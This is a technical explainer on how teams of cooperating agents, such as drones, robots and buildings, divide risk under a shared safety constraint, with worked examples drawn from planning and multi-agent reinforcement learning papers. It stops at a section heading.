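# How cooperating AI agents split risk under a shared safety constraint

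## What does it mean for a team of agents to share a safety constraint and split its risk?

A shared safety constraint is a single limit on damage, or on the chance of failure, that applies to a whole team of agents. For example, the operator of four drones surveying a flooded valley might accept a 4% risk per flight of losing an aircraft. The drones can meet that limit by running a 1% risk each, or one can fly close under a cliff at a 4% risk while the other three stay in open air and run practically none. The limit allows both splits and many in between, but it doesn't determine which one the team should use.

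The same gap appears wherever several machines draw on one allowance, such as robots that carry a load together, buildings on one electricity grid, or districts that send their traffic through one city centre. A planner may compute the split before the team sets out. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error on rewards that depend on all their actions, a split can also emerge without anyone choosing it. A split is spread if all the agents carry similar amounts of risk and concentrated if a few of them carry most of it. The literature uses the word "share" for several different things, so we need to know what the agents are splitting before we can ask which kind of split learning produces or which is safer.

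### One limit for the whole team

The standard model is the constrained cooperative Markov game, which Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, set out as follows. At each time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$. Each of $N$ agents sees part of it, its observation $o_{i,t}$, and picks an action $a_{i,t}$. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on all the actions together. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the joint policy $\pi$ is simply all of these rules taken together:

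$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$$

The product means that the agents choose separately when they act, even if they trained together. Each step yields a shared reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ for progress on the task and a shared cost $c(s_t,a_t)\ge 0$ for danger or damage. Over an episode of $H$ steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can make later steps count for less, the expected totals are

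$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

and the team's problem is to make $J_R$ as large as possible subject to $J_C\le d$. The number $d$ is the risk budget. For the drones, $r$ could count the ground they photograph and $c$ the aircraft they lose, with $d=0.04$ and no discounting. Neither $c$ nor $d$ carries an agent's index, which is why the model leaves the split open.

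$J_C$ is an average, so it can stay under its cap even when some outcomes are bad, as long as good ones make up for them. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated buildings to stay comfortable while limiting how far their combined electricity demand rose above a grid cap. The excess averaged 28.73 kWh over three training runs, just within the budget of 28.76 kWh. But the standard deviation across the runs was 7.48 kWh, which is too much scatter around that average for all three to be within budget, so at least one of the three trained teams exceeded it.

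A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation instead: $\Pr(\text{any violation})\le\Delta$. The two kinds are close relatives. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, a designer who sets the cost to 1 on entry into a failure state, and to 0 otherwise, gets an expected cost that is essentially the probability of failure. With a team, though, it matters what the 1 stands for. If the drones' cost is 1 for every aircraft lost, the cap limits the expected number of losses. If it is 1 for the first loss only, the cap limits the probability of losing any. Suppose a storm brings down all four drones together on one flight in a hundred, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The expected number of losses is 0.04, which uses up the whole budget, while the probability of losing any aircraft is 0.01, a quarter of it. (A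 stricter rule that forbids any violation at any step also exists, and under that one there is no risk to split.)

Some studies report both quantities. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) trains agents under a cap on expected cost and also reports the violation rate, the fraction of test episodes in which the cost exceeded the cap.

The two kinds of cap also differ in how the agents' shares of risk add up. Call an agent's probability of failing its exposure. Under the first kind of cap, the shares sum to the total exactly, because the four drones' exposures always add up to the expected number of aircraft lost, whether or not the failures are related. Under a chance constraint, the sum is only an upper bound, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). For example, four independent risks of 1% make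 a 3.94% chance of losing at least one drone, slightly under the limit. As *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) sets out, a designer can therefore replace a joint chance constraint with individual ones whose limits sum to no more than the joint limit, and any plan that satisfies all of them also satisfies the joint constraint. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this step risk allocation, by analogy with dividing a scarce resource, and treats the individual limits as quantities for the planner to choose.

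Much of the work on safe multi-agent learning has no team budget. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent its own cost functions and limits, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the multi-agent part of its benchmark in the same way. In these models the designer fixes in advance how much risk each agent may take, so there is no split left to choose, and no agent can use any risk allowance that another leaves unused.

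Parimi and Williams (2025) argue against equal individual limits in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*. In a search-and-rescue mission, one robot may have to enter a hazardous zone while the others stay in safe areas. Uniform limits would probably make the mission impossible, even though the team's total risk is acceptable. Their planner therefore keeps one global budget $\Delta$ and reallocates individual budgets $\delta_i$ within it. In the planning model of *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (2022), the shared risk budget is the only link between agents that never meet at an interaction point.

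The way results are reported can hide how a team splits its risk, even when the split is measurable. Patel and Truong follow a benchmark convention that averages the cost over agents at each step and then sums over time, so a team of four whose members incur costs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores the same as a team with costs of 4, 0, 0 and 0.

To make an optimiser respect the budget, the usual device is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which folds the constraint into the objective:

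$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Kushwaha and colleagues read $\lambda$ as a price, the amount of reward the team must give up for each unit of cost it incurs. In an example from *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), one action brings a reward of 10 at a safety cost of 5, and another brings a reward of 9 at a cost of 1. Each action's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. When $\lambda$ is 0, the first action scores higher. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the scores are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second, more cautious action is chosen. The choice switches at 0.25, where the one extra unit of reward equals the penalty for the four extra units of cost. Planners can use $\lambda$ to trade risk between agents, and learning algorithms raise it when the team's total cost exceeds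 its limit. It has to respond to that total because, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out, agents that each optimise their own Lagrangian can together break a global limit.

### Four meanings of an agent's share

A penalty per unit of danger sets how much danger counts against the team, but not which agent the danger is attributed to. There are at least four ways to attribute it.

In the most literal sense, splitting risk means dividing exposure, which is the probability that a given agent fails or the safety cost it incurs itself. The opening example divided exposure into 1% for each agent.

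Causal contribution is how much an agent's actions change the team's safety cost, whoever suffers it. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that crosses on a red light. It may not put the other cars in immediate danger, but the resulting traffic can soon cause hazards for others. Contribution is hard to measure when an accident depends on more than one agent. Suppose two cars enter an unprotected junction and crash because neither gave way. Either car could have prevented the crash by waiting, so each car's contribution is the whole of the damage, and the two contributions add up to twice the actual damage.

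Game theory offers ways to average such effects. The Shapley value averages an agent's effect over every order in which the team could have been assembled, and the Banzhaf index averages it over every possible subset of the other agents. Either would assign half the crash to each car. According to *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), researchers often use both to define degrees of blame. However, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, showed that assigning blame by Shapley value does not reliably give agents an incentive to perform better, while the Banzhaf index can assign them too much blame. Any figure for causal contribution therefore depends on the method, and a study that quotes one should name the method.

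Penalty share is the fraction of the penalty for the shared constraint that a training algorithm charges to one agent. Cao and colleagues write it as $\rho_i$, with all the shares summing to 1, and train agent $i$ on the reward

$$r_i^{\text{eff}}=r_i-N\lambda\rho_i\,c$$

With equal shares, $N\rho_i=1$ and every agent has the ordinary penalty weight $\lambda$. With unequal shares, the same team cost $c$ is weighted more heavily for some agents than for others, but the budget does not change. The motivating case is a narrow corridor with a delivery robot at each end, one of which carries an urgent package. The constraint rules out a collision but does not specify which robot waits. If the robot without the urgent package bears more of the penalty, it learns to yield.

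Finally, an agent's criticality is how much the team loses if that agent fails, regardless of how likely the failure is. In the extreme case, the agent is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail.

These four can pick out four different agents in one team. Suppose the north drone photographs the foot of the cliff, which is the most dangerous work. The east drone crosses the valley on the way to its own sector, and the north drone has to swerve towards the rock to let it pass. The south drone can slow down at little cost to the survey, so the training algorithm charges it the most. And the west drone carries the only radio link to the base, so that without it no pictures arrive at all. With invented numbers:

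| Drone | Exposure (chance of loss per flight) | Causal contribution (fall in the team's expected losses per 100 flights if this drone took its most cautious route) | Penalty share | Criticality (part of the survey lost with the drone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.5% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 25% |
| East | 0.5% | 2.0 | 0.15 | 25% |
| South | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 25% |
| West | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 100% |

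The exposures add up to the permitted 4%. The north drone is the most likely to crash, but rerouting the east drone would improve the team's safety far more than anything the north drone could do. Fitting a second radio would remove the single point of failure but would not lower the crash rate.

The south drone bears 55% of the penalty but only an eighth of the exposure. A penalty gives an agent a reason to avoid danger, so an agent with a high penalty share tends to end up taking less risk. Reading the penalty column as a measure of who is in danger would therefore be close to backwards. The penalty also changes an agent's behavior only where the agent has some influence. The south drone is penalized when the north drone hits the cliff, but it can do little to prevent that, so it learns nothing from most of its penalty.

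In the three buildings trained by Cao and colleagues, where the "risk" was demand on a power grid, the buildings with larger shares of the risk cut their electricity use more. The learned shares were 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218, compared with 0.333 each under an equal split. In a matched test episode, the buildings used 37.6, 32.7 and 18.9 kWh less electricity, respectively, than they did when trained on equal shares. Larger shares can't explain all of these cuts, because the third building used less electricity even though its share had fallen below one third. The first two buildings were also overcooled to begin with, so cooling less could make them more comfortable as well as relieve the grid. These results come from a single episode of one training run.

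A method can also be designed so that each agent's share of the penalty matches its causal contribution. Zheng and colleagues compute how sensitive the team's violation is to each agent's action and penalize each agent in proportion. In their example, three robots push a shared load past an obstacle, and at one moment a single robot has to steer the load aside while the other two keep it moving. Penalizing all three equally leaves them deadlocked. The measure captures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot whose push is keeping the load clear of the obstacle can score as high as one that is driving the load into it.

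### How concentrated is a split?

Two numbers summarise a set of shares $s_1,\dots,s_N$ that sum to 1. The largest share is self-explanatory. The effective number of bearers is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

It equals the team size when all shares are equal and 1 when one agent carries everything. (Economists know the sum in the denominator as the Herfindahl index of market concentration.) For the drones' exposures it gives:

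| Split of the 4% | Largest share | Effective number of bearers |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 25% | 4 |
| 2.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 62.5% | 2.3 |
| 2%, 2%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 2 |
| 4%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 1 |

One number is not enough to describe concentration, because the largest share and the effective number of bearers can rank teams differently. In the second and third rows, the team with one drone at 2.5% is more concentrated by largest share, but the team that puts all its risk on two drones is more concentrated by effective number of bearers.

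Both measures work for any of the four meanings of share, once the figures have been scaled to sum to 1, but the result for a given team can depend on which meaning is used. The learned penalty shares of the three buildings have an effective number of 2.8 out of a possible 3, which is nearly even, but this is little evidence of how evenly the buildings contributed to the excess demand. Neither measure reflects the total risk, so a team with a 0.1% risk all on one drone has an effective number of 1, the same as a team with a 4% risk all on one drone. The measures also ignore criticality, so a 4% risk on the west drone, with its radio, scores the same as a 4% risk on the south drone.

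Averaging risk over time can hide how it is split on each flight. Suppose that on every flight one drone takes the cliff, at a risk of 4%, and the others take no risk. If it is always the north drone, the team has a fixed risk-bearer. If the four take turns, each has an average risk of 1% over many flights, and the effective number computed from those averages is 4, the same as if they had split the risk evenly on every flight. But on any single flight, the effective number is 1. To distinguish taking turns from an even split, we have to compute the effective number for each flight before averaging.

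Crash records alone are not enough to measure how a team splits its risk. When a flight ends in a crash, nearly always only one drone has crashed, so a tally of losses makes risk look concentrated even on flights where all four drones ran the same 1% risk. The calculation needs each drone's probability of failure given its role on that flight. To estimate this, an evaluator has to record which drone flew where and repeat the same assignment many times. Training methods also differ in whether the split can change with roles. Cao and colleagues use the same penalty shares in every state of the world, while Zheng and colleagues recompute the shares at every time step, so the penalty can follow a role as it passes from one robot to another.

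## What split does an optimal planner choose?

If a planner knows how dangerous each route is, and how much each extra bit of risk saves time or improves quality, it can calculate the split that gets the most work done within the team's risk limit. In the standard models, the planner gives the most risk to the agents that gain the most from it. The split can be very uneven, as in one firefighting example where one of two aircraft gets 99.2% of the risk.

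### From one limit to individual limits

The planner starts with risk allocation, the step from the previous section that replaces the team's limit with individual ones. If $F_i$ is the event that agent $i$ fails, $\Delta_i$ is that agent's own bound, and $S$ is the team's limit on the probability that any agent fails, then

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_i F_i\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i \Pr(F_i)\;\le\;\sum_i \Delta_i\;\le\;S$$

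The first step is Boole's inequality, which holds because if two agents fail on the same flight, the sum of probabilities counts that flight twice, while the union counts it once. The second step holds if every agent keeps to its own bound, and the third because the planner chooses the bounds to fit within $S$. Nobody needs to know how the failures are related, and each agent can check its own bound without looking at the others. The technique is still used. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies it to the many separate constraints on a single system.

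The drawback is that the team may run less risk than its operator allows. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* calculates the gap. If no two failures can happen together, there is no gap. If all $N$ failures always happen together and each has a bound of $S/N$, the true probability of failure is at most $S/N$, as with the storm in the previous section that brought down all four drones. If the failures are independent, the gap is on the order of $S^2$. For a 1% limit, the paper puts the true probability at about 0.99%, and an exact calculation gives at least 0.995%, however many agents share the limit. Boole's inequality therefore leaves almost none of the allowed risk unused when limits are small and failures are mostly unrelated, but it can leave much of it unused when failures have a common cause. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022)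 leaves to future work some sharper bounds (Kwerel's, Kounias' and Hunter's), which account for how often pairs of failures coincide.

Any set of bounds that sums to $S$ is safe in this sense, so the planner can pick the most useful one. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* illustrates the choice with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes nearly all the risk at the corner instead of keeping the same distance from the wall all the way round.

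### Why the optimum equalises marginal benefit

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, carried this idea over from the moments of one race to the members of a team. Let $J_i(\Delta_i)$ be the lowest cost, in time or fuel for example, that agent $i$ can achieve with a risk bound of $\Delta_i$. More risk opens up shorter or lower routes, so $J_i$ falls as $\Delta_i$ rises. The planner's problem is

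$$\min_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N}\;\sum_i J_i(\Delta_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\Delta_i\le S$$

Suppose one agent would save 5 minutes if it had slightly more risk to spend, and another would lose only 3 minutes by giving up the same amount. Moving the risk from the second agent to the first saves the team 2 minutes. The planner can go on making such transfers until no gap is left, so at the optimum every agent that takes any risk gets the same benefit from the last bit of it:

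$$-J_i'(\Delta_i)=p\quad\text{for every agent with }\Delta_i>0$$

An agent ends up with no risk at all if even its first bit would be worth less than $p$.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this can move the split. Two aircraft share a risk budget of 0.1%. The first needs $9/x$ minutes to do its part of the job with $x$ percentage points of risk, and the second needs $1/y$ minutes with $y$ percentage points. An even split of 0.05 each takes $180+20=200$ minutes of flying in total. At that split, extra risk saves the first aircraft time at a rate of $9/x^2=3600$ minutes per percentage point and the second at a rate of $1/y^2=400$, so the planner should move risk to the first. The rates are equal when $9/x^2=1/y^2$, or $x=3y$, which gives the first aircraft 0.075 and the second 0.025. The first aircraft's time falls from 180 to 120 minutes and the second's rises from 20 to 40,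 for a total of 160 minutes.

### A market for risk

One central computer could solve this problem for the whole team. Ono and Williams instead split the work among the agents, with a procedure modelled on a market:

1. A coordinator announces a price $p$ per unit of risk.
2. Each agent finds the plan that minimises its own cost plus the price of the risk it uses, $J_i(\Delta_i)+p\,\Delta_i$, and reports that amount of risk as its demand.
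3. The coordinator adds up the demands. If they exceed $S$, it raises the price, and if they fall short, it lowers the price. The agents then plan again, until demand equals $S$.

In the two-aircraft example, the demands at price $p$ are $3/\sqrt p$ and $1/\sqrt p$. A price of 400 is too low, because the aircraft ask for 0.15 and 0.05, twice the budget. A price of 2500 is too high, because they ask for 0.06 and 0.02, less than the budget. At 1600 they ask for 0.075 and 0.025, which is the optimal split. The price is the Lagrange multiplier on the team's limit, and no money changes hands. Economists call this kind of price adjustment tâtonnement. If the agents' demands fit within $S$ even at a price of zero, the limit does not affect the plan. If the demands exceed $S$ at every price, the problem has no solution.

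The agents have to share only their demands, not their routes. *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon* (Williams and Ono, 2010) shows that the procedure reaches the same optimum as central planning, and that the coordinator typically accounts for less than 0.1% of the computing time.

That proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that each additional bit of risk reduces cost by no more than the one before. Ono and Williams prove that this holds for linear motion, Gaussian disturbances, and convex costs and constraints. They argue that an agent with two workable plans can always fly halfway between them. The halfway plan's risk bound and cost need be no higher than the averages for the two plans, so the curve of cost against risk never rises above the straight line between them. The argument fails when there is an obstacle, because a path halfway between passing a tree on the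 left and passing it on the right runs into the tree.

Ono and Williams timed three methods on teams of two, four and eight agents, with ten runs on randomly generated constraints for each team size. These are the average times in seconds:

| Method | Two agents | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Market, simple price steps | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |
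| Market, Brent's method | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |

The simple version of the market changes the price in proportion to the excess demand, and it is slower than central planning at every size. Most of the market's speed advantage comes from replacing that rule with Brent's method, a standard algorithm for finding where a function crosses zero. From two agents to eight, the time for central planning grows 23-fold and the time for the faster market grows about sixfold. The market slows as agents are added because every round lasts as long as the slowest agent takes. Ono and Williams note in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2009) that the agents computed in parallel and that the times leave out communication delays.

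### The water tanker and the reconnaissance aircraft

Ono and Williams's main example is a pair of unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire. A tanker drops water and a reconnaissance aircraft watches the fire with its sensors. Both work better at low altitude, where they are also more likely to hit the ground. Losing either one ends the mission, and the operator limits the probability of that to 0.1%.

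In the simulation, both aircraft start at an altitude of 0.5 units and fly forward at a constant speed, with random errors in their altitude. They cross the fire at the sixth and seventh of ten time steps. The planner minimizes only their altitude above the fire, and weights the tanker's altitude 100 times as heavily as the reconnaissance aircraft's. The optimal plan gives the tanker a risk of 0.0992%, or 99.2% of the total, and the reconnaissance aircraft a risk of 0.0008%, or 0.8% of the total, so the effective number of risk bearers is 1.02. The tanker takes 99.9% of its risk above the fire. It dives just before the fire and climbs as fast as it can afterwards, because flying low anywhere else brings no benefit.

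This lopsided plan is no more likely to fail than an even one. Losing either aircraft ends the mission, so the chance of failure stays within 0.1% whichever aircraft carries the risk. The split changes which aircraft is more likely to crash.

The extreme split also brings surprisingly little benefit. The optimal plan has a total cost of 53.77. With the same parameters, the total cost would be about 56.6 (5% higher) for an even split and about 54.1 (less than 1% higher) for a split of 90% to 10%. The differences are small because of the shape of the Gaussian distribution. The tanker has to stay about 3.3 standard deviations above the ground with almost the whole budget, and about 3.5 with half of it, so doubling its risk lowers this height by only about 5%. An optimiser will still choose the extreme split because it takes any improvement, however small. The unevenness of an optimal split is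 therefore a poor guide to how much evening it out would raise the total cost.

### When the optimum concentrates risk

In the example with costs $9/x$ and $1/y$, one aircraft's cost has nine times the weight of the other's, but it gets only three times the risk. In the firefighting model, the tanker's altitude has 100 times the weight, and the tanker gets about 124 times the risk. The results differ because returns diminish at different rates. With costs of the form $w/x$, the benefit of extra risk is inversely proportional to the square of the risk already taken, so the optimal shares are proportional to $\sqrt w$. In the firefighting model, the benefit is roughly inversely proportional to the risk already taken, so the shares are roughly proportional to $w$.

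If returns don't diminish, the planner gives the whole budget to one agent. Suppose each hundredth of a percentage point of risk saves the first aircraft 10 minutes and the second 9, however much risk they already have. With a budget of 0.1%, or ten such units, giving everything to the first aircraft saves 100 minutes, an even split saves 95, and giving everything to the second saves 90. The first aircraft therefore gets the whole budget, even though it saves only about a tenth more time per unit. This case also causes a problem for the market. Brent's method needs total demand to change continuously, but the first aircraft's demand drops from as much risk as it can get to none as the price rises past 10.

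An optimal planner splits risk equally between identical agents when extra risk brings each one diminishing returns. Suppose two aircraft share a total risk of 0.1, and each takes 5 divided by its share of the risk, in minutes. The best split is 0.05 each, for a total of 200 minutes. A split of 0.075 and 0.025 takes 267 minutes, because the aircraft that gives up risk loses more time than the other saves.

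But identical agents can also get a concentrated split if risk is only useful in large amounts. Suppose surveying a cliff requires a 4% risk, and a drone limited to 1% can't photograph any of it. Four identical drones that share a 4% budget then do best by sending one drone to the cliff and keeping the other three away. It doesn't matter which one goes, but if the software always breaks the tie the same way, the same drone will carry the risk on every flight.

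### When the limit applies to a total score

A team limit can apply to the team's score instead of the loss of an agent. *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2012) limits the probability $\varepsilon$ that a team's total score falls below a threshold set by the planner. The agents earn points by finishing tasks on time, but travel speeds and task durations are uncertain. Each agent picks its tasks to maximise the score it can guarantee with probability $1-\varepsilon_i$, and the team's threshold is the sum of these guaranteed scores. The planner has to choose the individual risks $\varepsilon_i$ so that the team's total score falls below the threshold with probability $\varepsilon$.

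Under this kind of limit, the individual risks can be much larger than the team's risk, because one agent's bad luck can be offset by another's good luck. (When the limit is on losing any agent at all, another agent's good luck is no help.) If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and every agent gets the same risk, the rule is

$$\varepsilon_i=\Phi\big(H\,\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\big),\qquad H=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

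where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of agent $i$'s score. The factor $H$ runs from $1/\sqrt N$, when all agents are equally variable, to 1, when a single agent accounts for all the uncertainty. For six equally variable agents and a team risk of 5%, each agent can plan with a risk of 25%. If each planned with 5% instead, the team would miss its promise only about 0.003% of the time, which means that it would be promising far too little.

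Ponda and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on six aircraft with 60 tasks. Some tasks offered high rewards with high uncertainty, and others offered lower rewards with little uncertainty. Some aircraft were fast but erratic, while others were slow but predictable. They set $H$ to 0.58, which turns a team risk of 5% into 17% for each agent. The team was too cautious without this adjustment, but with it, agents planning separately did as well as a central planner that assigned tasks greedily, one at a time.

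Ponda (2012), in *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, compared more strategies on missions of the same size, at team risks of up to 5%. For a team of identical agents, she tried three rules, based on an assumed Gaussian, exponential or gamma distribution of individual scores. All three beat planning without an adjustment, and they differed little. The exponential rule did best at higher risk levels and the Gaussian rule at lower ones.

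For a mixed team of erratic and predictable agents, two of Ponda's rules gave every agent the same risk and a third gave the erratic agents more. For example, if the erratic agents' scores vary twice as much as the others' and the team risk is 5%, the equal rules give every agent 24%, while the unequal rule gives the erratic agents 30% and the predictable ones 14%. The team scored significantly lower under the unequal rule, which Ponda attributes to some agents planning too aggressively and others too cautiously.

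In these missions, $\varepsilon_i$ describes only how sure an agent is of its own score, and nothing crashes, so the results aren't evidence that teams should spread the risk of a crash. Ponda compared rules of thumb that she fixed before any planning began, so the comparison doesn't show that an equal split is optimal, and she treats the best allocation as an open question. The results may not carry over to conditions that can affect all the agents at once, such as strong wind. A later paper, *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2013), reports that strategies based on knowledge of the agents' score distributions did better than earlier rules of thumb.

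### Agents that can get in each other's way

Ono and Williams assume that the agents are linked only through the shared budget, so their aircraft can't block or hit each other. Parimi and Williams drop that assumption. Their planner searches for routes on a graph of waypoints and resolves collisions between robots one at a time, by barring one of them from a certain place at a certain time. If the detour requires more risk than that robot's budget allows, the planner reallocates the team's budget in one of two ways. The quicker way takes budget from robots that can manage with less and gives the robot taking the detour the minimum it needs. The other way sets a price for risk, as in Ono and Williams's market, and lets each robot trade path length against risk at that price.

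Parimi and Williams tested the transfer and price methods on 1,500 problems with teams of five and ten robots, in a simple two-dimensional world and in simulated indoor scenes. They varied the budget from the lowest total risk at which the team could reach its goals to the total risk of the shortest routes. At the tightest budget, the transfer method succeeded 74% of the time in the two-dimensional world and 76% in the indoor scenes, and the price method succeeded more often. With a slightly larger budget, both succeeded almost every time. The price method also found shorter routes when the budget was medium or large.

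Parimi and Williams also tested fixed equal budgets for teams of ten on hard problems, and these failed on every problem at every budget level. When the planner started from equal budgets but could change them, it did about as well as from any other starting point. This is strong evidence against rigid equal limits, which fail as soon as one robot out of ten needs more than a tenth of the budget. The results don't show whether the best plans were very uneven, because they cover success, travel time and total risk but not how the risk was divided among the robots.

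Their guarantees are also weaker than Ono and Williams's. Both reallocation methods are heuristics that can miss the best plan or find no plan when one exists. "Risk" is a score for closeness to obstacles, estimated by a neural network and added up along the route, so limiting it does not guarantee a limit on the probability of a crash.

Exact planning is possible in some settings where agents interact. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* presents an exact method for vehicles sharing a road junction. The computation stays manageable as long as only a few vehicles meet at any one point. In simulation, the method let through up to twice as much traffic as traffic lights or a first-come, first-served rule, while keeping collision risk within a set limit.

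Other planners divide risk according to danger instead of benefit. *Chance-Constrained Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainties* (2023) divides the collision probability each robot may accept among the robots and obstacles it could hit, with larger shares for closer robots. According to the paper, equal division can be too conservative and make workable plans hard to find. The distance-based rule is quick to compute, but it allows more risk where risk is hard to avoid, which may not be where accepting risk saves the most time.

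### One price for every agent

Ono and Williams's market and Parimi and Williams's price method both charge every agent the same price for risk, so a 0.01% chance of losing one aircraft counts as much as a 0.01% chance of losing another. Both planners minimise altitudes and path lengths, which measure how efficiently each agent works but not how well the team could recover from a particular loss.

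In the firefighting mission this makes no difference, because the team can't recover from either loss. It would matter for the four survey drones of the previous section. That team loses a quarter of the survey if it loses the north drone, but all of it if it loses the west drone, which carries the only radio. If the west drone could save slightly more time near the cliff than the north drone, the market would send the west drone there.

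Parimi and Williams suggest that an operator who finds a plan too aggressive for one agent can tighten the team's risk budget to get a more balanced plan. A tighter budget lowers the agent's risk but doesn't necessarily make the split more even. In the example with costs $9/x$ and $1/y$, halving the budget to 0.05% gives the two aircraft 0.0375% and 0.0125%, which is still a three-to-one split.

A separate cap on each agent's risk would limit the imbalance directly. The planner could instead weight each agent's risk by the damage its loss would do. If $c_i$ is that damage, the limit becomes $\sum_i c_i\Delta_i\le B$, where $B$ is the total expected damage the operator accepts, and the condition for the optimum becomes $-J_i'(\Delta_i)=p\,c_i$. The marginal benefit of risk at the optimum must then be larger for an agent whose loss would do more damage. If losing the first aircraft in the example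 did nine times as much damage as losing the second, the conditions would be $9/x^2=9p$ for the first and $1/y^2=p$ for the second, so the best plan would give them equal risks.

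## How do learning algorithms decide which agent pays for a violation?

A planner can calculate a split in advance because it knows how much each agent gains from extra risk. A team that learns by trial and error doesn't know this, so it acts, observes the damage and adjusts. The split then depends on how the training algorithm assigns penalties for that damage. The standard method gives every agent the same penalty. Two methods from October 2026 penalize agents by different amounts. SafeDiSTL gives the largest penalties to the agents whose actions affect the violation most, and LiRA searches for the shares of the penalty that raise the team's total reward. Both did better on average than the standard methods they were compared with. But in one task, equal penalties did at least as well as SafeDiSTL once both used the same measure of damage, and LiRA's gains are small compared with the variation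 between training runs.

### One penalty for the whole team

The usual way to train a team under a shared limit alternates between improving the policies and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\hat C-d)\big]_+$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of all the agents' policies, $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ are step sizes, $\hat C$ is the team's average cost in recent episodes, and $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and zero. This primal-dual update raises $\lambda$ while the team is over its budget $d$ and lowers it while the team is under.

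Suppose the four survey drones have a budget of 0.04 lost aircraft per flight, $\lambda$ is 10 and $\eta_\lambda$ is 50. If the team loses 0.10 aircraft per simulated flight, $\lambda$ rises by $50\times0.06=3$, so each lost aircraft now subtracts 13 points of reward. If losses later fall to 0.03, $\lambda$ drops by 0.5. It settles only when the average loss matches the budget, or when it reaches zero because the team stays within budget without a penalty. The multiplier works like the price in the market for risk, but it responds to measured losses instead of the agents' stated demands. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the multiplier can be hard to tune. If $\lambda$ is too low early on, the team breaks the limit while it learns, and if $\lambda$ is too high, the team learns slowly.

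Every agent then trains on the reward $r-\lambda c$. Neither $\lambda$ nor $c$ depends on the agent, so a crash lowers each of the four drones' rewards by the same 13 points, whichever drone caused it.

Equal penalties don't have to produce equal changes in behavior. The push on agent $i$'s own parameters is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial J_R}{\partial\theta_i}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial J_C}{\partial\theta_i}$$

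The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every agent, but $\partial J_C/\partial\theta_i$ measures agent $i$'s own influence on the team's cost. The penalty pushes an agent more strongly the more it influences the cost, and not at all if it has no influence. With unlimited data, then, a shared multiplier would already direct the correction to the agents that can make it.

This influence is hard to estimate because a learning algorithm learns from episodes in which all the agents act at once. After a crash, it discourages whatever each drone was doing at the time, even if that drone had nothing to do with the crash. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but they can make learning slow or leave the team stuck. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest penalizing each agent for the extra risk its actions add, and say that a general solution is still an open research problem.

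### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

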